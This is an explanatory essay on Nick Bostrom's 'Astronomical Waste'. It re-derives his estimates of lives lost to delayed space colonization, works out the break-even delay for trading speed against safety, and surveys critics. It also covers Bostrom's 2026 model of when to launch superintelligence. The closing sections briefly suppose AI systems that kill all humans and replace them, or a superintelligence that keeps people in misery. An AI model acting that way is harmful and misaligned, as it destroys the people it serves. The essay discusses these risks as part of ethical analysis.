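# Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste": the 2003 estimate of lives lost by delaying space colonization

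## How Bostrom counted the lives lost to delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses with each year it delays settling the stars. The seven-page paper, published in the journal *Utilitas*, is subtitled "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development". An opportunity cost is the value of what one could have had by acting differently. Stars give off light whether or not anyone lives near them, and that light could support people leading good lives, so Bostrom reasoned that each year it goes unused is an enormous loss. He concluded that a utilitarian should nevertheless care far more about whether space settlement ever happens than about how soon, which seems at first to conflict with his own calculations.

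Bostrom's calculation counts potential lives, meaning lives that people could live if resources were used to support them, but that no one is living yet. Whether failing to create such a life counts as a loss depends on one's ethics. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever lives, so one more happy life makes the world better even if nobody would have missed it. Bostrom thinks the failure is also a loss under many other moral views, as long as they add up welfare without giving each person less weight as the population grows and without discounting future welfare. He allows that the same may be true of views that only partly meet these conditions.

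Nobody knows whether space settlement will happen, so the argument uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives. The probability that matters most in the paper is existential risk, the risk of ending Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtailing its potential. Examples include an asteroid that killed everyone and a collapse from which the survivors could never rebuild.

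Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. It is roughly 150 million light years across, a small part of what a spacefaring civilization might reach. He explains in a footnote that he chose a limited region because the larger the region, the less sure one can be that nobody else will have colonized much of it first.

### Simulated minds

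The larger of Bostrom's two estimates concerns simulated minds, that is, people whose mental processes run on a computer instead of a biological brain. It has three inputs. The supercluster holds about 10¹³ stars. A civilization with very advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from the energy of each one. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough of its surroundings adds little to the bill. So:

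10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds

That is the number running at any one moment. If each mind lives for a century, the supercluster supports 10³⁸ lives per century.

The loss from delay is the value lost because colonization starts later than it could have. Settlers who reach a star one century sooner can use one more century of its light. Across all the stars, that extra light would support 10³⁸ lives, however long the settlers take to get there. This holds only if an earlier start makes every arrival earlier by the same amount, with the same ships reaching the same stars in the same order.

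A century contains 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, so dividing the lives lost per century by that number gives about 3 × 10²⁸ lives lost per second. Bostrom writes 10²⁹, which is barely the nearest power of ten. A few paragraphs later he writes "more than" 10²⁹, which is too high by a factor of about three.

### Biological humans

Bostrom also made a second estimate using only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could house a person. He assumed that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, a little more than Earth's population today, so 10¹³ stars could sustain 10²³ people at once. If each person lives for a century, the loss is 10²³ lives per century of delay, or about 3 × 10¹³ per second. Bostrom correctly reports the loss per second as more than ten trillion lives.

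The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, entirely because one star can support about 10¹⁰ biological humans but about 10²⁵ people simulated on computers.

### The figure Bostrom set aside

Bostrom first gives a much larger estimate than either of these, from the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, of at least 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century of delay, but chooses not to rely on it. He cites a short 2002 version of Ćirković's work. The fuller version, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, contains the derivation, which is based on energy rather than the number of stars.

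Ćirković's calculation begins with the supercluster's light output, which he sets at 10¹² times the Sun's, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ joules over a century. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's temperature. Because of this minimum, known as Landauer's limit, colder computers can process more information with the same energy. Ćirković supposes that the computers run at 2.73 K, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, where the minimum is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. A century of light is then enough to process about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. He assumes that the civilization captures a tenth of this, leaving 5 × 10⁶⁹, and divides by 10²³ bits per human being to get 5 × 10⁴⁶ "potentially viable human lifetimes".

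The problem is the figure of 10²³ bits, which covers one second of human life but which Ćirković's division treats as covering a lifetime. Ćirković takes it from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who calculated it in 1979 from the heat a person gives off. A human body dissipates about 200 watts at about 300 K, and Dyson took a moment of consciousness to last about a second, so each moment uses about 200 joules. Dividing that by the energy needed per bit at that temperature gives roughly 10²³ bits.

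A century-long life contains 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds. Dividing 5 × 10⁴⁶ by that gives about 1.6 × 10³⁷ lives per century, which is within a factor of ten of Bostrom's 10³⁸. The rest of Ćirković's paper is about "observer-moments", short slices of experience. His original number is fine as a count of those, so his only mistake was calling them "lifetimes".

| Estimate | Lives lost per century of delay | Lives lost per second of delay |
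|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, simulated minds | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Bostrom, biological humans | 10²³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Ćirković, as printed | 5 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| Ćirković, corrected to century-long lives | 2 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |

Bostrom made a different objection, that the calculation assumes lost energy can be put to productive use in ways no known technology comes close to managing, which is a strange assumption for a lower bound. The temperature shows why this objection is fair. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, calculate the temperature of a shell of machinery completely enclosing a star as the star's temperature multiplied by the square root of the star's radius over the shell's radius. For a star like the Sun, at 5,800 K, a shell near 2.73 K would have to sit about 21,000 times as far out as the Earth, a third of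 a light year away. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would need roughly the mass of the Earth. At the same thickness, the cold shell would need more than a thousand times the mass of the Sun. A much thinner film would need less, but the assumption still would not be conservative.

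At 290 K, about room temperature, the corrected figure drops by another factor of a hundred, to about 1.5 × 10³⁵ lives per century. The calculation then amounts to counting the warm human bodies that a tenth of the supercluster's light could keep running. The agreement between Bostrom's figure and the corrected one for a computer near absolute zero therefore means little. The corrected figure is based on that temperature and human body heat, while Bostrom's is based on a design for a giant computer and a guess about neurons, so the two could easily have differed by much more.

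### How firm the inputs are

Bostrom's count of 10¹³ stars is crude but looks safe. *The Universe within 100 million Light Years*, an online atlas page, lists 5 × 10¹⁴ stars inside that distance, fifty times as many, though for a somewhat wider region. However, the computers would run on starlight, and most stars are much dimmer than the Sun. Ćirković gives the supercluster's total output as several times 10¹² Suns. Bostrom in effect assumes that each star could power as much computing as the Sun, so his figure probably overstates the available energy by a factor of two or three, which hardly matters in an estimate of this kind.

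The estimate depends more on the figure of 10⁴² operations per second, which Bostrom took from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury. Bradbury proposed the "Matrioshka brain", a set of computing shells nested around a star like Russian dolls, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Scharf and Witkowski calculated that thermodynamics would limit a structure at 290 K that captured a Sun-like star's light with 90% efficiency to about 10⁴⁷ irreversible bit operations per second. They allow about a thousand bit operations for each floating-point operation (one step of ordinary computer arithmetic), which gives a ceiling of 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second, 100 times Bradbury's figure.

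Wright found that nesting the shells brings little or no advantage for computation, and that the best use of a given mass is generally a small, hot shell. This barely affects the estimate, since the ceiling of 10⁴⁴ applies to a single shell. The ceiling is also not quite absolute. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) points out that Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and that a machine can in principle avoid it by performing any computation reversibly. Signals take minutes or hours to cross a structure of this size, which would seriously handicap one vast mind but not 10²⁵ separate minds that each occupy a tiny part of it.

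So physics allows 10⁴² operations per second, with room to spare, but it is unclear whether anyone could build a computer that fast. In *Matrioshka Brain*, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) put the power of such a machine at 9 × 10¹⁸ times that of Sunway TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. If they mean computing power, that is about 10³⁶ operations per second, a million times less than Bradbury's figure. TaihuLight drew about 15 megawatts, and equally efficient hardware running on all of a star's light would reach roughly the same speed. Bradbury's figure therefore depends on hardware about a million times more efficient than the best of 2017. Without that improvement, the number of minds that could be simulated at the same time falls to 10³², and the loss falls to 3 × 10²² lives per second of delay.

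The estimate of the brain's computing power is the least certain of the three figures. Bostrom gives 10¹⁷ operations per second as a typical estimate and notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec had gone lower. Later estimates have stayed fairly close to this. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, which would raise the count of minds a hundredfold. Reproducing a person's experiences may require simulating the brain in more detail than that, but nobody knows how much more, because nobody knows what makes a brain conscious. If it required copying the chemistry of each neuron, the computation needed could be many orders of magnitude greater. At 10²² operations per second for each mind, the supercluster would hold 10³³ minds.

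Bostrom gives no source or argument for the figure of 10¹⁰ people around each star; his sentence begins with "suppose". The figure is extremely cautious about energy, since the Sun emits nearly 4 × 10¹⁶ watts for each of ten billion people and a human body runs on about 200. Whether settlers could build enough living space is a guess. Most stars are dim and few are known to have a planet like Earth, so much of that space would have to be built from asteroids and planets. But settlers would need only a tiny fraction of the available light, and they would not have to solve any problem about machine consciousness. A sceptic therefore has less reason to reject this estimate than the other one.

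### What the count takes for granted

Bostrom presents his figures as lower bounds. If his inputs are right, they are lower bounds on the population a civilization could support by devoting the resources to it. They are not forecasts, because a civilization might settle every star and choose to keep its numbers small, or spend the energy on something else. Ćirković is more explicit about this. He estimates a maximum and does not try to predict the social factors that would determine the actual population. An expected value would be 10³⁸ multiplied by the probability that people reach the stars and then use them in this way, and the estimate does not include that probability.

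The larger estimate also assumes that a simulation of a brain would have experiences. Many philosophers of mind accept this and many do not, and Bostrom does not argue for it in the paper. He sensibly accounts for the disagreement by also giving an estimate for biological humans only, which is lower by a factor of 10¹⁵.

He also briefly discusses whether these lives would be good. People commonly suppose that most human lives today are worth living, and a civilization able to colonize a supercluster could surely provide at least tolerable conditions. The weak point is the assumption that it would do so. Powerful societies have often failed to treat people well when they could have, and if a large share of these lives were miserable, the total well-being that matters to a utilitarian would shrink or even become negative.

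The estimate also depends on whether the region is empty. Ćirković explicitly assumes that humanity is the first technological civilization in the supercluster. If others are already there, or arrive first, a human delay wastes much less starlight because they would be using it.

Finally, the settlers have to be able to get there. Ćirković wrongly describes superclusters as the largest structures that gravity holds together. Most are not bound by gravity, and the expansion of the universe is slowly pulling them apart. In the very distant future, the Milky Way and its near neighbours will be alone. This is less of an obstacle for settlers who set out reasonably soon. The Virgo Cluster, at the centre of the supercluster, is about 55 million light years away. By Ćirković's formula, the horizon beyond which no signal can ever pass is some 17 billion light years away, about three hundred times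 as far. The cluster will stay within reach for billions of years, though colonies there would eventually lose touch with colonies here and could not pool their resources at the end.

The trip would take at least 55 million years, however, and people may never attempt it. If they never leave the Milky Way, which has about 10¹¹ stars, and they remain biological, there would be 10²¹ people alive at once. Each second of delay then means losing about 3 × 10¹¹ potential lives, nearly forty times the present population of the Earth.

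## The case for putting safety before speed

Bostrom argues that a total utilitarian should put preventing human extinction before speeding up colonization. On his figures, each second of delay loses at least ten trillion potential lives, so bringing colonization forward by one second, through research or a more productive economy, would do more good than almost any charity. But this calculation assumes that colonization will happen. Humanity might destroy itself first, which would lose all the lives that colonization could have supported rather than one second's worth.

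Galaxies last for billions of years, but actions today are unlikely to shift the date of colonization by more than years or decades. The date therefore affects only a small fraction of the possible future, so it matters much less than the chance of colonizing at all, which affects the whole of that future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom judges that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

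### The break-even delay

Bostrom gives that figure without any working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the resources last T years and support v lives per year once people are using them. If people start at once, with a probability of p − d of surviving to do so, the expected number of lives is (p − d) × v × T. Suppose instead that they wait D years and use the time to raise their chance of survival by d, to p. They then have T − D years left, and the expected number is p × v × (T − D). The break-even delay is the longest delay worth accepting in return for the extra safety, which is the D that makes the two equal:

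(p − d) × v × T = p × v × (T − D)

D = T × d/p

If T is one billion years and d is one percentage point, D is 10 million years divided by p. Since p cannot be more than 1, D is at least 10 million years. It is 20 million years if the delay raises the chance of survival from 49% to 50%, and 500 million if it raises it from 1% to 2%. A pessimist therefore has more reason to wait than an optimist, provided that waiting raises the chance of survival by the same number of percentage points in both cases.

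The number of lives per year, v, cancels out of the comparison between safety and speed. On Bostrom's larger estimate, a billion years of settlement would hold 10⁴⁵ lives. One percent of that is 10⁴³, which is also the number lost by starting 10 million years late. On the smaller estimate, the total is 10³⁰ lives and one percent is 10²⁸, which again equals the loss from a delay of 10 million years. Someone who doubts that computers could house people, or who thinks the star count is badly wrong, should still rank safety above speed.

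The absolute numbers matter only when comparing speed or safety with something else, such as helping people who are alive now. Even on the smaller estimate, one second of delay loses nearly four thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth, so a total utilitarian would rank both speed and safety above ordinary aid. But if the whole future held only another 300 billion people, cutting existential risk by one in a billion would save 300 lives in expectation, and a good vaccination programme might do better.

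Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and he sums up the utilitarian's goal as "Minimize existential risk!" He slightly exaggerates when he writes that even the slightest effect on the probability of colonization outweighs any effect on its date. By the formula, when survival is nearly certain, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by at least one in a billion. An action that brought colonization forward by ten years and added a one-in-a-billion risk would therefore be worth taking. Such cases must be rare, though, because a technology powerful enough to bring colonization forward by a decade would probably raise or lower the risk by far more than that.

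The maxim favours faster work when speed makes survival more likely, as it might in deflecting asteroids. However, its derivation assumes that serious danger ends once humanity colonizes space. If the danger continued, the future at stake would be shorter.

### What a year of delay costs

One billion years is a round number, and the result is easier to check by estimating the share of humanity's potential that a year of delay destroys. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts this share at about one part in five billion. He argues that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters", even though whole galaxies become unreachable each year, which might seem a reason to hurry.

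*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains the astronomy behind the number. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, a signal sent today at the speed of light can only ever reach galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies. Measured in today's distances, its radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region loses 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%.

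At this rate, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of at least 50 million years. Ord adds that a year's delay would also be worthwhile if it made the civilization one part in five billion better at whatever it does in each galaxy, or made its ships faster by the same fraction. The true threshold for ships is even lower, because the volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed.

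Paul Christiano reached a similar figure with almost no astronomy. In a 2013 post on the blog *Rational Altruist*, also titled *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that because the universe is at least ten billion years old, its accessible value should not be shrinking by more than about one part in ten billion a year. If it were shrinking much faster, it would be a strange coincidence that so much was left. Ord's rate is about twice Christiano's limit, which is close for an argument that uses a single number.

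| Basis of the estimate | Share of potential lost per year of delay | Break-even delay for one percentage point of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Resources that last one billion years, which gives Bostrom's figure | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Ord, from galaxies moving out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Christiano, from the age of the universe | at most about 1 in 10 billion | at least about 100 million years |

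The delays in the table assume that survival is nearly certain once people have taken the extra care. If survival is less certain, the delays are longer.

Bostrom and Ord count different physical losses. Bostrom counts unused starlight in the Virgo Supercluster, which will itself stay within reach for billions of years. Ord counts galaxies that move permanently out of reach, and suspects that the lost starlight may hardly matter. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilization that could harvest this energy would get more than fifty times as much from a star's matter as the star would ever have radiated. Nobody knows whether that is feasible. If starlight is the only usable source, each year of delay still wastes only a small share of the total, because stars like the Sun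 shine for about ten billion years and the smallest ones for trillions.

Ord's rate also depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy driving the expansion stays constant. If the expansion is not accelerating, these limits on how far we could reach may not exist.

### Whether the energy is worth more later

A more radical suggestion is that a civilization should not hurry to use its resources even after collecting them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that a civilization wanting to compute as much as possible should spread out early, gather its materials and then lie dormant for more than a trillion years. They offered this as a possible reason why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

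The proposal rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which falls in proportion to temperature. The coldest place to dump waste heat will eventually be the background radiation that fills space, which cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have fallen from 2.7 K to a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and a joule of energy could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. Reversible computing avoids most of this energy use, but a computer still has to erase bits to correct errors or reuse memory. Ord treats the gain as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such temperatures.

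If this were right, using starlight now would be almost as wasteful as ignoring it. Humanity would still have a reason to start colonizing space, because uncollected matter keeps burning up or drifting out of reach.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that there is no need to wait. Erasing a bit means moving its disorder somewhere else, and the 2017 argument assumes that the background radiation is the only place to put it. Today's universe has plenty of other places. An ideal heat engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure and push the disorder into the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits this erases depends on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of space, so the civilization loses nothing by erasing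 them now.

Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would benefit a civilization that controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up the temperature differences within it. In their model, such a civilization gains almost nothing by exploiting each small drop in the background temperature as it comes, but a great deal by waiting for the minimum. Even then, it could postpone the wait by walling off some of the background radiation and using it as a new cold object, as long as it had matter for the walls.

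The reply seems right, and it means Bostrom's original complaint still holds, because starlight escaping into empty space carries its disorder beyond anyone's control. But the dispute hardly affects the choice between safety and speed, because a year of delay loses only a small share of the available matter and energy, whether it is better to compute early or late.

### When earlier is not better

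So far an earlier start has counted as a small gain. Ord questions this in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He considers a burst of progress that puts science, the economy and everything else one year ahead of where they would have been. If something external sets the date of humanity's end, such as the Sun burning out, people skip a year at today's standard of living and gain a year at the final, presumably much higher, standard. But if progress itself causes the end, through an invention that leads to extinction soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year without gaining another.

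Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* puts this into symbols. Let v₀ be the value humanity produces per year now, v₁ the value per year at the end, and t the number of years by which progress moves forward. For small changes:

If the end date is fixed, the gain is (v₁ − v₀) × t.

If the end moves forward too, the gain is −v₀ × t.

Bostrom's estimate of lives lost per second applies to the first case, where v₁ is the population of a fully settled supercluster and v₀ is negligible by comparison. In the second case, a faster start gains none of those lives, and a delay would do slightly more good than harm. Ord does not try to settle which case is more likely. Asteroids and supervolcanoes fall under the first, and nuclear war and the early exhaustion of resources fall under the second. As an exception, he notes that hastening progress can be worthwhile even when most of the danger comes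 forward with it, if moving forward a year lets humanity skip that year's share of the risk.

If humanity ends at the same level either way, a year's head start is worth the same whether the future lasts a million years or a billion, while preventing extinction is worth a thousand times more in the longer future. Bostrom's preference for safety reflects this difference. Head starts are also hard to achieve. Ord suggests that moving all of civilization forward by a year might take about as much effort as a year's work by everyone alive, so even a very effective project would more plausibly gain days.

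### Improving the future as well as protecting it

Christiano argued in *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013) that progress which only speeds things up brings the same future sooner. The philosopher Nick Beckstead thinks Bostrom's argument neglects ways of changing what that future is like. He agrees that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and finds Bostrom's case for safety over speed somewhat plausible. But even if preventing catastrophe matters more than speed, it does not follow that it is the best way to help the far future. People might also change the far future in smaller but lasting ways, through the values, laws and institutions they pass on.

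Beckstead illustrates the difference with two examples. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison mainly made it arrive sooner. The United States Constitution could easily have been a different document, and once in force it became hard to change. Extinction would be far worse than a bad constitution, but where an extra hour of work does the most good also depends on how many people are already working on each problem and how much they can achieve. Beckstead thinks this gives some support to broad efforts such as improving education and political systems, though he does not regard the question as settled.

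Bostrom replied that existential risk already includes getting permanently stuck in a very poor state. He said the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and that sufficiently good civilizations might all end up close to the best possible course. He conceded that if futures vary smoothly in quality, the calculation must be more complicated.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a current version of Beckstead's view in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). He multiplies the chance of surviving this century by how good the future will be if we do, as a share of the best that is feasible. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the future would be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%),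 or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

These inputs are close to MacAskill's own views, but the 10% is very hard to check, and the comparison is between complete solutions to two problems, which nobody can achieve. MacAskill says the strongest objection is that progress on quality is difficult, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. His suggestions include preventing a few people from concentrating power, giving advanced AI good values, and making better decisions about who governs space.

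MacAskill and Guive Assadi go further in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), arguing against Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which tells altruists to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They say this would be the right focus if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. But they think many lie in between, and that the coming century could lock in values, institutions and a distribution of power for a very long time.

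A small improvement in the quality of the future can justify a long delay. Raising that quality from 10% to 10.1% of the best feasible level increases the future's value by one percent. If the resources last a billion years, that improvement would be worth a delay of nearly 10 million years.

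## The case for speed

Total utilitarians put safety first because extinction would prevent so many future lives. People who hold a person-affecting view may disagree, because they count only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so they don't see creating extra happy people as a gain in itself. In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom finds that this view makes speed far more important. Other writers care about the far future but argue that an AI or alien civilization would use the resources if humanity died out, so less would be lost than Bostrom's figures suggest.

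### The stake of people alive now

Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will live to see space settlement. Each of the six billion people alive in 2003 would then lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. He considers that loss similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank every other cause.

Future generations count for little in this calculation. An act large enough to change the future also changes which sperm fertilizes which egg, so different people are born. Bostrom reasons that the act typically leaves no future person better or worse off, because those people would not otherwise have existed.

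The answer changes if some people alive today might benefit from space settlement themselves, perhaps because researchers find a way to halt ageing. Bostrom argues that technological forecasts have been too unreliable for anyone to put the chance below, say, 1%. Those who benefit might live billions of subjective years with greatly expanded mental powers. A 1% chance of a billion years gives an expected 10 million years, or 250,000 times the 40 years at stake before.

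That sum assumes that each extra year is worth as much as the last. Bostrom admits that money does not work this way, since Bill Gates does not seem much happier than many people with far less, but he thinks longer life and greater mental powers might. The 1% figure is also weakly supported. Bad forecasting is a reason not to put the chance at zero, but it does not favour any particular number.

People alive today can benefit from space colonization only if humanity survives and they live long enough to see it. Nearly all of them would die during a century's delay. Bostrom concludes that a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

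### When to launch a superintelligence

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another 2003 paper, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and asked whether people should hasten or slow its development. He treated the question much more fully in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he asks what timing would be best for people alive today.

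The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

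(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

This cut-off depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to the average life. If it added only 20, the cut-off would be 33%. The cut-off also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. A 3% annual discount rate, which several of Bostrom's later models use, lowers it to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing.

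In practice people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's next model gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before launch, which matches the 40 years of remaining life, and assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

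(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). The table applies this rule to several cases.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
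|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If safety work is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting gains so little that people might as well launch unless the risk is extreme.

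The appendix of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how other assumptions change these results. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting at 3% lengthens the wait from 9 years to 11. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to under 7 years, and if extra years of life also become less valuable the more one has, it rises to a little over 8. The recommended wait varies much more when the risk falls by only 1% a year. It starts at zero, rises to 29 years with discounting, returns to zero when life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to about 4 years when extra years also become less valuable.

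The assumed death rate also makes the models' launch dates too early. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's people die each year, rather than the assumed 2.5%, because most people are still far from old age. A short delay would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as in the model. Using 0.8% in the rule above lowers the launch risk in the 10% case from 19% to about 6%. The death rate would climb as today's population aged, but the best wait would still be considerably longer than 9 years.

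### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety work to progress moderately while researchers can study only weaker systems, then much faster once they have the finished system. At that point, they could test it directly and use its own abilities to help make it safe. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, followed by slower gains.

A month's delay is therefore most valuable just after the system is ready. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Waiting earlier gains less safety, and people keep dying in the meantime. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, developers should launch soon after it passes repeatedly and extend the pause to keep working on it if it fails.

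The best launch date also differs between people. The old and the sick may not survive a long pause, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. Bostrom therefore finds that giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch. Good anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would favour a later launch, because people could wait decades at little risk.

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Governments might enforce a pause badly, drive the work into secret programmes, or never lift it. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause for safety work while it is ahead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are a few months at most, shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his models.

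The 2026 paper sets aside for future work the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist. In a footnote, it cites the 2003 paper for the result that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower existential risk. The two papers are therefore consistent, but they reach very different answers. In the 2026 model, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about five months when survival is otherwise nearly certain, compared with more than 10 million years in the 2003 paper.

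### Objections to counting only life expectancy

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to advocate speed and then disown the advice as a mere calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the one that counts future generations, which may come too late. He is also alarmed that policymakers might take the results literally.

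Häggström also objects that the models measure well-being and largely leave out what people want. He cares about future generations, for example, but the calculation doesn't include that preference. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but if he is even roughly right, people are far more cautious than the models assume.

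Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, may be too much to ask, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The models cannot represent consent because they assume that a single planner chooses the launch date for everyone.

Bostrom answered similar criticism on LessWrong, a forum where he also posted the paper. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth knowing because it might be part of a more plausible view. When commenters pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, he agreed that this favours waiting, but added that people also love their parents, who have less time. He accepted that readers might well quote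 the paper as a general case for acceleration, and said the same was true of much of his other work.

Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results. One commenter adjusted the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this adjustment lengthens the wait from 9 years to nearly 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

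The same commenter also objected to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of doom to mean the share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 96% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that actively killing people may be morally different from letting technology proceed. It is harder to answer the commenter's further point that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think a 96% chance of killing everybody is even worse than killing 96% of people, because nobody would be left to rebuild.

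Replacing the 1,400-year figure, which some commenters criticized as arbitrary, with a million years barely changes the basic timing model. In the 10% case, it raises the launch risk only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The model also omits outcomes worse than death, which is a more serious problem. A badly designed superintelligence, or a few people who controlled one, might keep others alive in misery.

Commenters also asked why Bostrom had not given more weight to other ways of saving people alive today, such as anti-ageing research or preserving their brains for later revival. He agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but said that anti-ageing research has been slow and that very few people choose preservation, even though it may already work.

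### Whether AI could take humanity's place

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, also favours speed mainly for the sake of people alive today. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, usually answer him with Bostrom's 2003 argument. Barnett replies that this argument applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. A large enough asteroid could end any chance that life from Earth would settle space. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, and could build a civilization and settle space themselves.

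Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive but would not destroy the potential for at least 10²³ future lives. He therefore compares the risk to those eight billion with the lives that faster medical progress could save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

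His examples hold up if AI would have prevented the deaths that occur during a delay, as he assumes. One percentage point of eight billion people is 80 million lives. He says nearly a billion people would die in a decade of delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, the total is only about 620 million, but that is still far more than 80 million.

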